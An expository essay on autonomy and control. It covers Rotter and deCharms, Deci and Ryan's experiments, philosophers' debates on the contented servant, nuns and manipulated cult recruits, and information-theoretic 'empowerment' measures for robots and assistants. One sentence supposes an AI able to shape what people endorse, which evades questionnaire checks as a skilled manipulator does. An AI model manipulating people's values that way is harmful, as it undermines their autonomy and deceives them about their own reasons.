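A woman who says "I had no control" may mean that nothing she did would have changed the result, or that somebody made her act as she did. Julian Rotter's *locus of control* concerns the first meaning. It is internal if people expect results to depend on what they do, and external if they expect them to depend on luck or on other people. In 1968 Richard deCharms, developing an idea of the psychologist Fritz Heider, wrote about the *locus of causality*, which concerns the second meaning. It is internal when a person feels that an action starts from her, and external when she feels that something is making her do it.

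Bernard Weiner, who studied how people explain success and failure, used the terms interchangeably. Deci and Ryan distinguish them because someone can be sure of getting results and still feel forced to act, like the worker paid for each shirt.

A person's locus of causality is external when he feels he has to act, even if the pressure comes from inside him, as when a man cleans his house out of guilt. DeCharms thought that anything done for a reward also had an external locus. Deci and Ryan revised this view because people can work towards a reward willingly.

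### The salesperson and the patient

Suppose a salesperson has a 90 per cent chance of earning her monthly bonus if she works Saturdays and a 20 per cent chance if she doesn't. A simple way to measure her control over the bonus is to subtract one from the other:

control over the result = P(result if she acts) − P(result if she doesn't) = .90 − .20 = .70.

Psychologists have used this definition in the laboratory. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson let people press a button or leave it alone, and varied how much their choice affected whether a light came on. People generally felt they had more control when they did.

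The salesperson's .70 would be the same whatever her reasons for working. She might work Saturdays because she likes her customers, or because she can't bear to see a colleague above her on the sales chart. In the second case, she reliably gets what she is aiming for but feels pressured the whole time.

A patient with cancer starts a drug that shrinks some tumours but not others. She has read about it, thinks it is worth trying and would make the same decision again. Once treatment is under way, P(result) is the same whatever she does, so her control over whether the tumour shrinks is zero, but she is still taking the drug for her own reasons.

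She did have control over whether to start the drug, and perhaps still has control over whether to stop. Control over outcomes always concerns a particular result, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it she has without saying over what. (Formal measures of power try to add it up across many possible futures.)

Deci and Ryan describe a 1984 dissertation by Kathleen King on patients like her, 50 people waiting for voluntary heart surgery, whose result depends mostly on the surgeon. Those with a stronger autonomy orientation, a general tendency to act from interest and choice, saw the operation more as a challenge than as a threat and felt better about it afterwards. But King measured a personality trait, not whether each patient endorsed the operation, and she used it to predict patients' attitudes rather than their recovery.

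*Choice and Ego-Depletion* (Moller, Deci and Ryan, 2006) mentions a closer match, in which patients at a pain clinic who had more reasons of their own for seeking treatment also reported more vitality. That could be because endorsing the treatment helped them, or because people in less pain have more energy and find it easier to be positive about a clinic.

### Why control over outcomes belongs with competence

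To feel in control of a result, a person needs to believe that it depends on some action and that she can perform that action. Rotter studied the first belief, and the psychologist Albert Bandura stressed the second in the 1970s. A girl may be certain that practising four hours a day would get her into music college, and equally certain that she couldn't keep it up.

According to Deci and Ryan, people who lack either belief tend not to act at all. The guilty cleaner and the driven salesperson hold both beliefs but still don't act willingly. Deci and Ryan therefore connect control over outcomes with the need for competence, and the locus of causality with autonomy.

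Competence involves more than control over outcomes. A switch gives people control over a light, but using it doesn't make them proud. Deci and Ryan describe interested people as looking for challenges that suit their abilities, which means tasks they might fail. A good chess player who only plays beginners can be almost certain of winning, but she won't feel that she is improving.

Pressure may even push people towards tasks like that. John Nicholls argued in 1984 that people trying to prove their ability will choose very easy tasks, where they can't fail, or very hard ones, where failure is excusable, while people absorbed in the task itself will choose something in between. Nicholls had only indirect evidence for this, but someone who chose a very easy task could plausibly gain control over the result and get little sense of competence from it.

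A 1982 experiment by Deci and colleagues shows how much results can differ from competence. They told some people teaching puzzles that they were responsible for making their students perform to a high standard. These teachers gave more orders and tended to hand over the solutions. Their students assembled twice as many puzzles as other students but solved only a fifth as many by themselves.

### When a reward depends on what people do

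Rewards are a useful test because an experimenter can decide how much control people have over them. *Self-determination theory and work motivation* (Gagné and Deci, 2005) cites a meta-analysis of 128 laboratory experiments in which tangible rewards lowered people's interest in an activity, though not all equally, while positive feedback raised it.

According to Deci and Ryan, rewards that people receive for doing an activity consistently lower their interest in it, while rewards that they receive whether or not they do it are the least likely to. People have a great deal of control over a reward they get only by doing the activity, and none over one they get regardless. So in these experiments, the people with more control over their rewards were also the ones who lost interest, probably because a reward that someone must earn feels more like an instruction.

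Rewards for doing *well* have more complicated effects, because they also signal that a person is good at something. They usually lower interest compared with the same positive feedback without a reward, but Judith Harackiewicz and colleagues found that these rewards can maintain or raise interest when the emphasis is on competence.

The wording of a reward offer can also affect people's interest in a task. In a 1983 experiment, Ryan, Mims and Koestner promised one group of students three dollars if they "performed well" on puzzles and another group three dollars if they "performed well, as you should". Both groups could earn the same money by doing the same thing, but the students who heard "as you should" were less interested in the puzzles afterwards.

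These findings don't apply directly to the salesperson, because the experiments mostly involved interesting activities and small rewards, and measured whether people continued after the rewards stopped. She may never have found selling interesting, and she can endorse earning a living without enjoying how she does it. Still, the experiments show that having more control over getting a payment can make it feel more controlling.

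### The same praise with and without pressure

Ryan's 1982 experiment applied the same idea to praise. College students worked on hidden-figure puzzles, and all of them received positive feedback. For some, the experimenter added words such as "should", as in "Excellent, you did just as you should". The others received praise without this pressure. Both groups learned that they had succeeded, but the first group was less interested in the puzzles afterwards.

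This is a good test because the two groups got similar information about their competence. But "just as you should" might also make the praise feel weaker, as if the student had only done the minimum, so some of the difference could be due to how competent the students felt. Deci and Ryan's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is hard to tell how much a single word like "should" matters.

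In another part of the experiment, Ryan told some students that the puzzles reflected creative intelligence and that some IQ tests used them. The university was competitive, so this made many of them feel that their self-esteem was at stake. They reported more pressure and tension than students who were encouraged to focus on the task, and later chose to spend less time on the puzzles. Ryan and Deci repeated this with recorded instructions, so that students would have less reason to please the experimenter, and got the same result.

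Pressure may also make people less interested in having control. In a 1982 dissertation, Yasmin Haddad praised 10- and 11-year-olds for solving anagrams, using controlling language with some of them but not others. She then told them there were four more to do and asked how many they wanted to choose themselves. Children who had heard the controlling praise wanted to choose fewer. This was mainly true of the girls, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

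### Succeeding under pressure

If control over outcomes alone mattered, people should feel equally good after a success whatever made them pursue it. Nix, Ryan and colleagues tested this in three studies in *Revitalization through Self-Regulation* (1999). They led some people to do an activity for autonomous reasons and others to do it under pressure. In two of the studies, they did so by changing the instructions. They then compared how people felt when they did well.

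People were about equally happy after succeeding in either condition, but those who had acted autonomously reported more vitality. The driven salesperson may therefore be pleased with her bonus and still come home exhausted.

Frederick and Ryan (2023), in *The Energy Behind Human Flourishing*, distinguish vitality from the tense energy that people get from caffeine or pressure. They cite a 1972 experiment by Thayer and Moore in which students did an intellectual task. Those who thought it was a test of their intelligence felt more tense and less energetic than the others.

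The happiness result is harder to interpret. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, particularly if success made nearly everyone cheerful and left little room for a difference to show. Still, the result fits the idea that success is good for people in its own right. Someone who cares only about happiness might conclude that the reason for acting hardly matters. Deci and Ryan would need to point to vitality, or something like it, to explain what that person is missing.

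### A free choice and a pressured one

Choosing gives people some control over what happens next, but it doesn't guarantee that they feel free. Moller and colleagues tested this because an earlier finding seemed to contradict their view. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues told students that they could decide which side of a debate to argue for, but that it would help the study a great deal if they chose a particular side. They all agreed, and then gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle than students who had no choice. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that choosing uses up a limited mental resource, an effect they called *ego depletion*.

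Moller and colleagues thought the hint, not the choice, had tired people out. In their first experiment they repeated the procedure and added students who could choose a side without a hint. In two further experiments, students chose between activities such as watching a film or listening to music, again with or without a hint. The hint steered each student who got one towards whatever the previous student without a hint had picked.

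The researchers then measured how long the students kept going at a different task. The table shows the average times in minutes.

| Task | Students | Free choice | Pressured choice | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing an impossible figure | 37 | 24.0 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| Spotting differences with one hand raised | 25 | 9.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Crossing out the letter *e* by complicated rules | 30 | 14.6 | 11.4 | – |

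In all three experiments, students who chose freely kept going longer than those who chose under pressure. They also scored higher on the second and third tasks, the only two where success was possible.

The first row is the most relevant to control. The pressured students could have argued for either side, whereas the students with no choice couldn't. The pressured students therefore had more control over what they did, yet on average they gave up six minutes sooner. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p < .09), so it is only suggestive. Free choosers did not last detectably longer than students with no choice (p = .49), so the experiment gives good evidence only that a free choice didn't tire people, not that choosing energised them.

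In the third experiment, three students ignored the hint and picked something else, which shows that the other options were open. Moller and colleagues replaced them, and report that including them would not have changed the main result. The other pressured students had the same control over the outcome but went along with the request. They felt less free in their choice than the free choosers did (about 4.6 against 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). This feeling explained part of the difference in scores between the two groups, but not the difference in how long they lasted.

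The free choosers may instead have done better because they were about to do something they liked, while the others were about to do something another student liked. But mood was about the same in the groups, and the students given no choice in the first experiment did fairly well even though they were also assigned another student's preference. Alternatively, the pressured students may have been annoyed with the experimenter and seen no reason to try hard. That would still be an effect of pressure, but not of running out of energy.

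The effects are also suspiciously large for one mild hint. Moller and colleagues' tables label the spread of the times as standard deviations, but the reported test results are only consistent with standard errors, which are much smaller. If the figures are standard errors, free and pressured choosers differed by about one standard deviation in every experiment. With only 12 to 15 students in each group, a difference of less than about three quarters of a standard deviation could not have reached significance, so small studies like these tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

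Ego depletion is now in doubt. In 2016 Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis led a replication in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants and a different task, and found almost no effect. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) agree that their theory needs revising, though they think it still explains the evidence better than its rivals. Moller and colleagues' comparison between free and pressured choice doesn't require the theory to be right, but it relies on the same kind of measure, so a large replication would be more useful than further argument about these 92 students.

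### Who decides when the visitors come

None of these experiments lasted more than an hour or so, and having a say over a puzzle is a small thing. Control over outcomes matters more to people who have lost most of it. In 1976 Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit 40 residents of a retirement home for about two months. He randomly divided the residents into four groups:

- One group decided when the visitors came and how long they stayed.
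- One group knew in advance when the visits would be but had no say in them.
- One group got visits at times they could neither choose nor predict.
- One group got no visits.

The residents who chose their visits ended up healthier, more active and more positive than those who got surprise visits or none. This is good evidence that control over outcomes can help people, even when they control something as minor as a visitor's schedule.

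But the residents who only knew when the visits would happen did about as well. Without this group, Schulz could have credited control with a benefit that predictability could explain, because anyone who decides when an event will happen can also predict it. The study can't show that choosing adds nothing, because with ten people in each group he could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In a 1978 follow-up, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that the residents who had been able to choose or predict the visits declined sharply after the visits ended. The other two groups, who had gained less, changed little.

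Deci and Ryan contrast this with a better-known study, *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976). A nursing home administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose which night to see a film, and each got a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff would take care of everything, including the plants. The residents given responsibility became more alert and active and felt better, and they were still doing better 18 months later.

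Deci and Ryan think the benefits lasted because Langer and Rodin encouraged residents to take the initiative, whereas Schulz only gave his residents control over one outcome. This is possible, but the two studies differ in other ways. Schulz's residents lost their visitors, while Langer and Rodin's residents kept their plants, so some of Schulz's residents may have just missed the company. The residents who could only predict the visits declined too, although they had never had any control over them.

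Langer and Rodin's evidence is also weaker than its fame suggests. They randomly chose which floor got which talk, but they had only two floors, so a kinder nurse on one of them could have caused the difference between the groups. The World Database of Happiness lists the study with 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. After 18 months, 7 of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

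In 1999 Virginia Kasser and Richard Ryan instead measured how far nursing-home residents' needs for autonomy and relatedness were met. Moller and colleagues report that residents who felt more autonomous had more vitality and were less likely to have died a year later. However, Kasser and Ryan did not assign residents to conditions. Staff probably make more decisions for very ill residents, who are more likely to die regardless of how much autonomy they have. Adjusting for residents' initial health helps, but frailty is hard to measure completely.

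These studies therefore don't show that long-term health depends on autonomy rather than control over outcomes. Langer and Rodin increased both at once, and Schulz didn't ask whether the residents endorsed anything. A better study would let some residents choose part of their routine and give others the same routine without a choice. Within each group, staff would explain the reasons for the routine and listen to objections with some residents but not others. The arrangement would also have to continue after the researchers left.

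### What it costs to lose control

The driven salesperson and the students who took the hint had control over their outcomes but still acted under pressure, so control over outcomes isn't enough for autonomy.

Control over outcomes isn't strictly necessary for autonomy either. The patient endorses a treatment whose result she can't affect, and a woman who sketches for pleasure may not be trying to achieve anything beyond the sketching. Harry Frankfurt's willing addict is a more extreme case, because he doesn't even control whether he takes the drug. People need some control over what they do to act at all, but that is much less than control over how things turn out.

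Autonomy and control over outcomes are connected in practice. Most people feel freer when they have a choice, and someone who has learned that nothing she does makes a difference may stop trying. If she does, she no longer has reasons for acting that she could endorse or reject.

Losing control over outcomes also harms people in its own right, because they need competence as well as autonomy. Frederick and Ryan write that frustrating the need for competence lowers vitality. In the survey of Belgium, China, the United States and Peru, feeling competent predicted well-being separately from autonomy and relatedness.

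If the woman who signed her bank account over to her brother was good with money, she may endorse the arrangement completely and still miss using that skill. She could make up for the loss by being good at something else that matters to her. The patient has fewer ways to do this if she has also lost her work and most of her strength to her illness. Her doctors can't give her control over the tumour, but they can let her choose the day of her treatment and tell her what to expect from it. Knowing about visits in advance seemed to help Schulz's residents about as much as controlling them, for as long as the visits continued.

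## When people endorse a life with little power

The woman with the bank account gave up control over her money. Some people give up control over almost everything and say they are happy with the arrangement.

A live-in servant might have an employer who decides when she works, whom she sees and whether she may leave town, and who keeps her passport. She might know all this and still think that serving the family is a good way to live. If autonomy is acting for reasons one endorses, she would seem to have plenty of it.

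Many philosophers think this can't be right, and argue as follows:

1. If endorsement is enough for autonomy, a contented servant who endorses her servitude is autonomous.
2. Such a servant is not autonomous.
3. So endorsement is not enough for autonomy.

Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, calls this problem the paradox of the willing slave or, in its feminist version, the paradox of the deferential housewife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes the best-known description of such a housewife, by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She wears the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job, and hardly forms any interests of her own. Andrea Westlund points out that Harry Frankfurt's theory seems to imply that this wife is autonomous, because she defers wholeheartedly.

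The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. But we can't tell from the conclusion what else autonomy requires. Control over outcomes is part of autonomy only if a lack of power is what keeps the servant from being autonomous, and the reason might be something else.

### What the servant might lack

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin discussed people who try to become free by giving up every wish they can't satisfy. He called this a retreat to an "inner citadel" and compared it to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. Berlin granted that self-denial can make people serene, but didn't see how it could make them freer. If it did, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want only what he allowed.

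Berlin later wrote that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to her, whether or not she wants to go through them. By that standard the servant is unfree. But Berlin was writing about political liberty, and someone could agree with him and still think the servant acts for her own reasons.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined what he called adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to having few options. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he doesn't want them. Elster thought people adjust in this way unconsciously, because wanting what one can't have is unpleasant.

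People also change their preferences by learning, and Elster suggested a way to distinguish learning from adaptation. Someone who has learned something usually keeps the new preference when her options change, but someone who has only got used to her situation may change back. If the servant would long to travel as soon as she got her passport back, her contentment was probably adaptive. Elster objects to the cause of her preference, so a servant who would choose the same life from a wide range of options could have little power and still have preferences of her own.

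John Christman also looks at how people came to want what they want. In his early test, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development and would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In his later version, a desire is her own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history. If the servant were appalled to learn that her employer had lied to her for years about life outside, she would fail this test.

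Joseph Raz does make circumstances part of autonomy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man in a small pit, with enough food to live on, who can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear but nothing important. The man wouldn't be autonomous in Raz's sense even if he learned to like the pit.

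Marina Oshana goes further in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998). Her cases include a man who chooses slavery and is content with it, and a subservient wife who finds her role satisfying. Oshana supposes both have reflected properly, but denies they are autonomous, because other people decide how they live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks autonomy requires "de facto power and authority" over the choices that shape a person's life. Two people with the same psychology and history could therefore differ in autonomy because of their circumstances.

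| | Could the contented servant qualify? | Does it require power over one's circumstances? |
|---|---|---|
| Deci and Ryan on autonomy | Yes, if she really endorses her reasons | No |
| Elster on autonomous preferences | Yes, if lack of options didn't cause her preference | No |
| Christman on autonomy | Yes, if she would accept how her preference arose | No |
| Berlin on liberty | No | Yes, in the form of open options |
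| Raz on autonomy | No | Yes, in the form of adequate options |
| Oshana on autonomy | No | Yes |

This disagreement is partly about words, because Oshana is describing a person's whole life, whereas Frankfurt and Christman are mostly describing particular desires. The servant could cook dinner for reasons entirely her own and still not run her own life. But some of the disagreement is real, because Deci and Ryan's need for autonomy also covers long stretches of life, and people can meet it however little power they have.

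### Whether she really endorses it

Deci and Ryan can accept that a servant who fully endorsed her life would be autonomous, but doubt that many servants fully endorse theirs. In *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, Ryan and colleagues connect introjected motivation with parents who show affection only when a child meets their standards. A servant with such parents may serve because she would feel worthless if she didn't, and sincerely describe her motive as loyalty.

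This reply works well for some of the philosophers' own examples. Paul Benson describes a successful 18-year-old student who regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body. Benson uses her as a counterexample to Christman, arguing that she passes Christman's test because the norms go so deep that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them. Self-determination theory is more plausible here, because it treats someone who works on her appearance to avoid feeling bad about herself as acting under pressure.

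Martha Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She was resigned to it, which falls well short of endorsing it, and she eventually left him. A questionnaire item on whether she accepted her situation might not, by itself, distinguish resignation from endorsement, but one on why she stayed probably would.

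Hill's wife is harder to explain away because she could pass the test of integration. Integrated motivation has to fit with a person's other values, and Ryan and colleagues note that people who keep some of their values in separate compartments may become defensive or tense when these conflict. A wife who valued both obeying her husband and her work as a painter might have this problem. But Hill's wife has so few values of her own that her obedience has little to conflict with.

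Deci and Ryan would reply that she has the same three needs as everyone else, whatever she values. If obedience frustrates those needs, she should show signs of it, perhaps low vitality or irritability she can't explain. Researchers could then investigate whether she is really content.

*Adaptive preferences versus internalization in deprivation* (2024) contrasts self-determination theory with the capability approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed to judge how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. According to the chapter, the capability approach assumes people can fully internalise values even in deprived conditions, whereas self-determination theory assumes they can't.

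LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptive preferences as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being. If deprived people can be sincerely and completely content, high scores on a well-being scale may hide their deprivation. But if Deci and Ryan are right, deprived people's contentment should be shallow, and good questions should reveal that.

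### Capabilities and the three needs

Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that she thinks everyone should have, including bodily health, safety from violence, practical reason, play, and control over one's political and material environment. *Nussbaum’s Capabilities and Self-Determination Theory’s Basic Psychological Needs* (DeHaan, Hirai and Ryan, 2015) compared these capabilities with the three needs, using online questionnaires given to 185 people in the United States and 171 in India.

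People with more capabilities also had their needs better satisfied, with a correlation of .86 in the American sample and .76 in the Indian one. They also had higher well-being, and need satisfaction accounted for much of the link between capabilities and well-being. For life satisfaction and mood, it accounted for 61 per cent of the link in the United States and 47 per cent in India. For vitality and a sense of meaning, the figures were 59 and 72 per cent.

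At these correlations, about 17 in 100 Americans and 23 in 100 Indians with below-average capabilities would still have above-average need satisfaction. Having few capabilities usually seems to leave people's needs less satisfied, so some of the servant's needs are probably less satisfied even though she is content.

The true link is likely to be weaker, though. The capability survey included a question about how easy people found it to enjoy the love and support of their family, which is close to asking whether they feel connected to others. The statistical model also fitted the data poorly and produced impossible correlations of 1.07 and 1.12 between the two kinds of well-being, so its other estimates should be read with some caution.

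DeHaan and colleagues also combined the three needs into one measure, so people with few capabilities may have scored lower because they felt less competent or more lonely, even if they felt just as willing in what they did. All the participants had a computer and an internet connection, so few of them can have lived much like the servant.

In *Fundamental freedoms and optimal functioning*, Bradshaw, Ferber and DeHaan (2025) reported three studies, one with 778 people from five countries. They again found that capabilities predicted wellness through the satisfaction and frustration of needs.

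Evidence of this kind can show that contented servants are rare, but one is enough for the philosophers' objection. If a servant serves for reasons she fully endorses and her needs are reasonably well met, she is autonomous by Deci and Ryan's definition, and they must either accept that or change the definition.

### Autonomous but wronged

Other philosophers do accept it, and hold that such a servant can be autonomous. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women say that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion, and objects to treating such women as dupes.

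Marilyn Friedman argues that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband may do so autonomously, if she stays because of religious norms that she really cares about. But Friedman adds that people's choices are a less reliable guide to what they care about under coercive conditions. She also argues that a woman who accepts norms that devalue her autonomy may still count as autonomous, though less so than a woman who rejects them.

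Westlund allows that a woman can be autonomously committed to a subordinate role if she is answerable for it, meaning that she can respond when others challenge her. A servant would meet this condition if she could explain why she values the work and consider the objection that her employer exploits her, but not if she could say only that he knows best.

On this view, the employer wrongs the servant by keeping her passport, even if she never asks for it. Philip Pettit, a philosopher who defines freedom as the absence of domination, would call her unfree even if her employer were kind, because she would depend on him to stay kind.

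Respecting the servant's choice to stay doesn't require anyone to respect her employer's choice to keep her passport, even though calling someone autonomous is often a reason to leave her alone. The police could make him return the passport without telling her to leave, and she could put it in a drawer and go back to work. This argument seems stronger than claiming that her endorsement must be false, because it explains what is wrong with her situation without assuming that anything is wrong with her mind.

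### A nun's vow

A nun who vows obedience gives up a lot of power, but few people would call her a victim. Suppose she enters a convent at thirty, after years of thought, and her superior then decides where she lives and what work she does. The Catholic Church's 1983 code of canon law requires at least a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows before she can make permanent ones. It also invalidates any vow made because of force, grave fear or deceit.

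She would easily pass Christman's test if she could look back on how her vocation developed and be glad of it. Elster would also have little to object to, since she had other options and knowingly gave them up. Sen similarly distinguishes fasting from starving, because a person who fasts could have eaten.

Deci and Ryan would judge her autonomy by her reasons for obeying. She acts autonomously if she values obedience as part of a religious life, and under pressure if she mainly dreads the disgrace of leaving. Ryan, Scott Rigby and Kristi King studied both kinds of religious motive in 1993. Christians who valued their religious practice for its own sake tended to have better mental health, and those who practised out of guilt or fear of disapproval tended to have worse.

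Oshana's account fits the nun less well, because someone else has authority over the direction of her life. Oshana could say that the nun chose autonomously to give up her autonomy. That description is coherent, but it is odd if the nun has obeyed for thirty years and would renew the vow every morning.

The nun may not even regard self-government as an ideal. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* makes this point about members of the Women's Mosque Movement in Egypt, who try to perfect their moral capacity through religious practice. It argues that neither Oshana's theory nor Westlund's can make sense of their agency, because both treat self-government as the ideal. Self-determination theory has less trouble with such cases, because someone can wholeheartedly endorse obedience.

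A nun today can leave her convent, and the police won't bring her back. In medieval England, the king's officers could arrest a runaway nun and return her to her order. Even if a nun from each period obeys for the same reasons and never thinks of leaving, Oshana should say that the modern nun is more autonomous because she has the power to leave, while Deci and Ryan have no reason to say so.

Both answers have something in their favour. The modern nun's freedom to leave doesn't explain why she gets up at five to pray or make the prayer any more her own. But if she loses her faith at fifty, she can act on her new reasons, and the medieval nun can't. Walsh recommends thinking of autonomy as extending over time and into the future, and argues that this helps explain when deference is compatible with it. The ability to leave is then a safeguard for a later self who may want something else. People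 can value that safeguard without including it in the definition of autonomy.

### Endorsement that someone else produced

Suppose a man at a low point in his life meets the leader of a small group. The leader finds out what he cares about, presents the group as the best way to serve it, and keeps him too busy to see the friends who might object. Nobody threatens him. A year later he gives the group most of his salary, does what the leader tells him, and is certain it is worthwhile.

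Philosophers usually discuss a more extreme version, in which a hypnotist gives someone a complete set of desires and makes them wholeheartedly approve of those desires. Frankfurt's theory appears to count the victim as autonomous, because it defines autonomy only by how a person's desires fit together now. Self-determination theory's questionnaires have the same problem.

Suppose the nun and the man both rate their reasons on Chen and colleagues' five-point scales. Each gives 5 to valued reasons, 1 to guilt and shame, and 1 to outside pressure. Each then has an index of

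3 × 5 − 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 12,

which is the highest possible score. Weighting the answers differently wouldn't help, because the answers themselves are identical. A questionnaire about need satisfaction might not help either, since the group gives the man company, praise and a sense of purpose.

Deci and Ryan could reply that real manipulators rarely succeed so completely. Many rely on guilt, fear of exclusion, or affection that stops when a recruit disobeys, and the questionnaires would often detect these as controlled motivation. But a more skilful manipulator would leave fewer signs of pressure, so the questionnaires would fail where manipulation had worked best. An AI that could shape what people endorse would raise the same problem.

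Christman's test does better at first, because the man would probably be horrified if he read the leader's private notes about how to recruit him. But a thorough manipulator might also teach him to be grateful for the deception, as something he needed at the time. Christman therefore requires that nothing distorts the imagined reflection, and someone has to decide which influences distort it. Convents also shape people, through silence, routine and limited contact with their families. A plausible difference is that the novice knows what the convent is trying to do and has years to change her mind, while the leader depends on the man not knowing.

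Raz can rule out the man's case more directly because he treats freedom from manipulation as a separate requirement. Gerald Dworkin's early requirement of procedural independence would also rule it out, and Deci and Ryan could adopt that requirement without giving up anything else in their theory. They would then have to admit that a person can be wrong about whether she is acting autonomously, even when she describes her feelings accurately.

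Giving the man more power wouldn't solve his problem. He could leave the group tomorrow with his passport and some savings, but he doesn't want to because of what the leader did to him. The nun has much less power than he does but a better claim to be acting for her own reasons. Together, the cases suggest that the premise about the contented servant is doubtful, but that the conclusion is true for a different reason. Endorsement isn't enough for autonomy because it also matters how a person came to endorse her reasons, which is separate from how much power she has.

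A researcher would need evidence from outside the questionnaire to tell the nun and the man apart. She could ask former members how the group recruits people and compare their accounts with what the group tells newcomers. With the man's consent, she could also show him what she had found, arrange for him to spend a few weeks with his old friends, and then ask for his reasons again. If his answers changed, she would have good reason to doubt his original ones. If they stayed the same, he might have made the group's values his own by then, or the leader might have prepared him for this kind of visit.

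## What formal measures of power count

Control over a single result is fairly easy to measure. The salesperson's control over her bonus was .70, the difference that working Saturdays made to her chance of getting it. But the nun gave up control over hundreds of things at once, and measuring how much power she has left requires some way of adding up her control over different things. Researchers who build robots and other artificial agents have proposed several. The best known is empowerment, which uses mathematics from information theory.

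### From a lamp to a definition

A woman tosses a coin to decide whether her lamp should be on or off, and a neighbour across the street can see only her window. If the switch works, he can tell exactly what she chose. If someone has cut the wire, he can't tell at all. *Mutual information* is the amount that an outcome reveals about the action before it. It comes in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, so the working switch gives 1 bit and the cut wire gives 0. As a formula,

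I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S),

where H(A) is the neighbour's uncertainty about her action before he looks, and H(A | S) is his uncertainty afterwards.

Mutual information depends on her habits. If she always leaves the lamp on, the neighbour learns nothing by looking, even though the switch works. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any pattern of choices could produce. The capacity of a noisy telephone line is the most information per use that anyone could reliably send over it.

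In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this idea to the link between what an agent does and what happens next:

empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S′).

Here p(a) is how often the agent would choose each action, and S′ is the state of the world some steps later. Because empowerment takes the maximum over every possible p(a), it measures what an agent could bring about, whatever it actually does.

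### Counting reachable futures

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with an agent on a grid that can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If it walks into a wall, it doesn't move.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
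| In the open | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 13 squares, 3.70 bits |
| In a corner | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 6 squares, 2.58 bits |

In the corner, two of the five actions only bump into a wall, so the agent can reach three squares in one step. Over two steps, it has 25 possible sequences of actions wherever it starts on the grid, but many of them end on the same square, and empowerment counts the different squares the agent can end on.

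Noise lowers a channel's capacity. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time, the lamp switch does the opposite of what the woman chose. Its capacity is then 1 − h(.1), or about .53 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A fault in one case out of ten removes nearly half a bit because she can never be sure which case she is in. A switch that does the opposite half the time has a capacity of 0.

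A switch that fails *every* time has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as a perfect switch, because the lamp still depends completely on what she does. She would get the wrong result every time until she knew about the fault, and then she could use the switch backwards.

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single measure that would apply to money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees, and the sugar around a bacterium. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to own even when they have no bottle to open. In each case, having the thing, or more of it, leaves the owner better prepared for whatever happens.

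The idea also has roots in psychology. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, cite Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, in which people may suffer when they find that their actions make no difference. They also cite a study in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. They take the term "intrinsic motivation" from Ryan and Deci, but use it for any drive built into an agent that needs no outside task, such as curiosity, so a program that maximises its empowerment counts as intrinsically motivated whether or not it can enjoy anything.

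Keeping options open is often a poor way to get something done. Salge and colleagues warn in their survey that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that leaves it with few options. Some tasks require going where there are few options, such as fetching wine from a cellar.

### Why researchers gave it to assistants

An assistant usually needs to know what the person wants. It can try to infer this from her behaviour, but people make mistakes, change their minds and don't always know what they want. If the assistant guesses wrong, it may pursue the wrong goal.

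An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment doesn't have to guess her goal. It can clear boxes out of a corridor without knowing which door she is heading for. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect and obey people. A robot could follow the empowerment version without understanding human language.

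Yuqing Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *AvE* (2020). Channel capacity is hard to compute, so their assistant maximised a rough substitute, the variety of places the person might end up if she acted at random.

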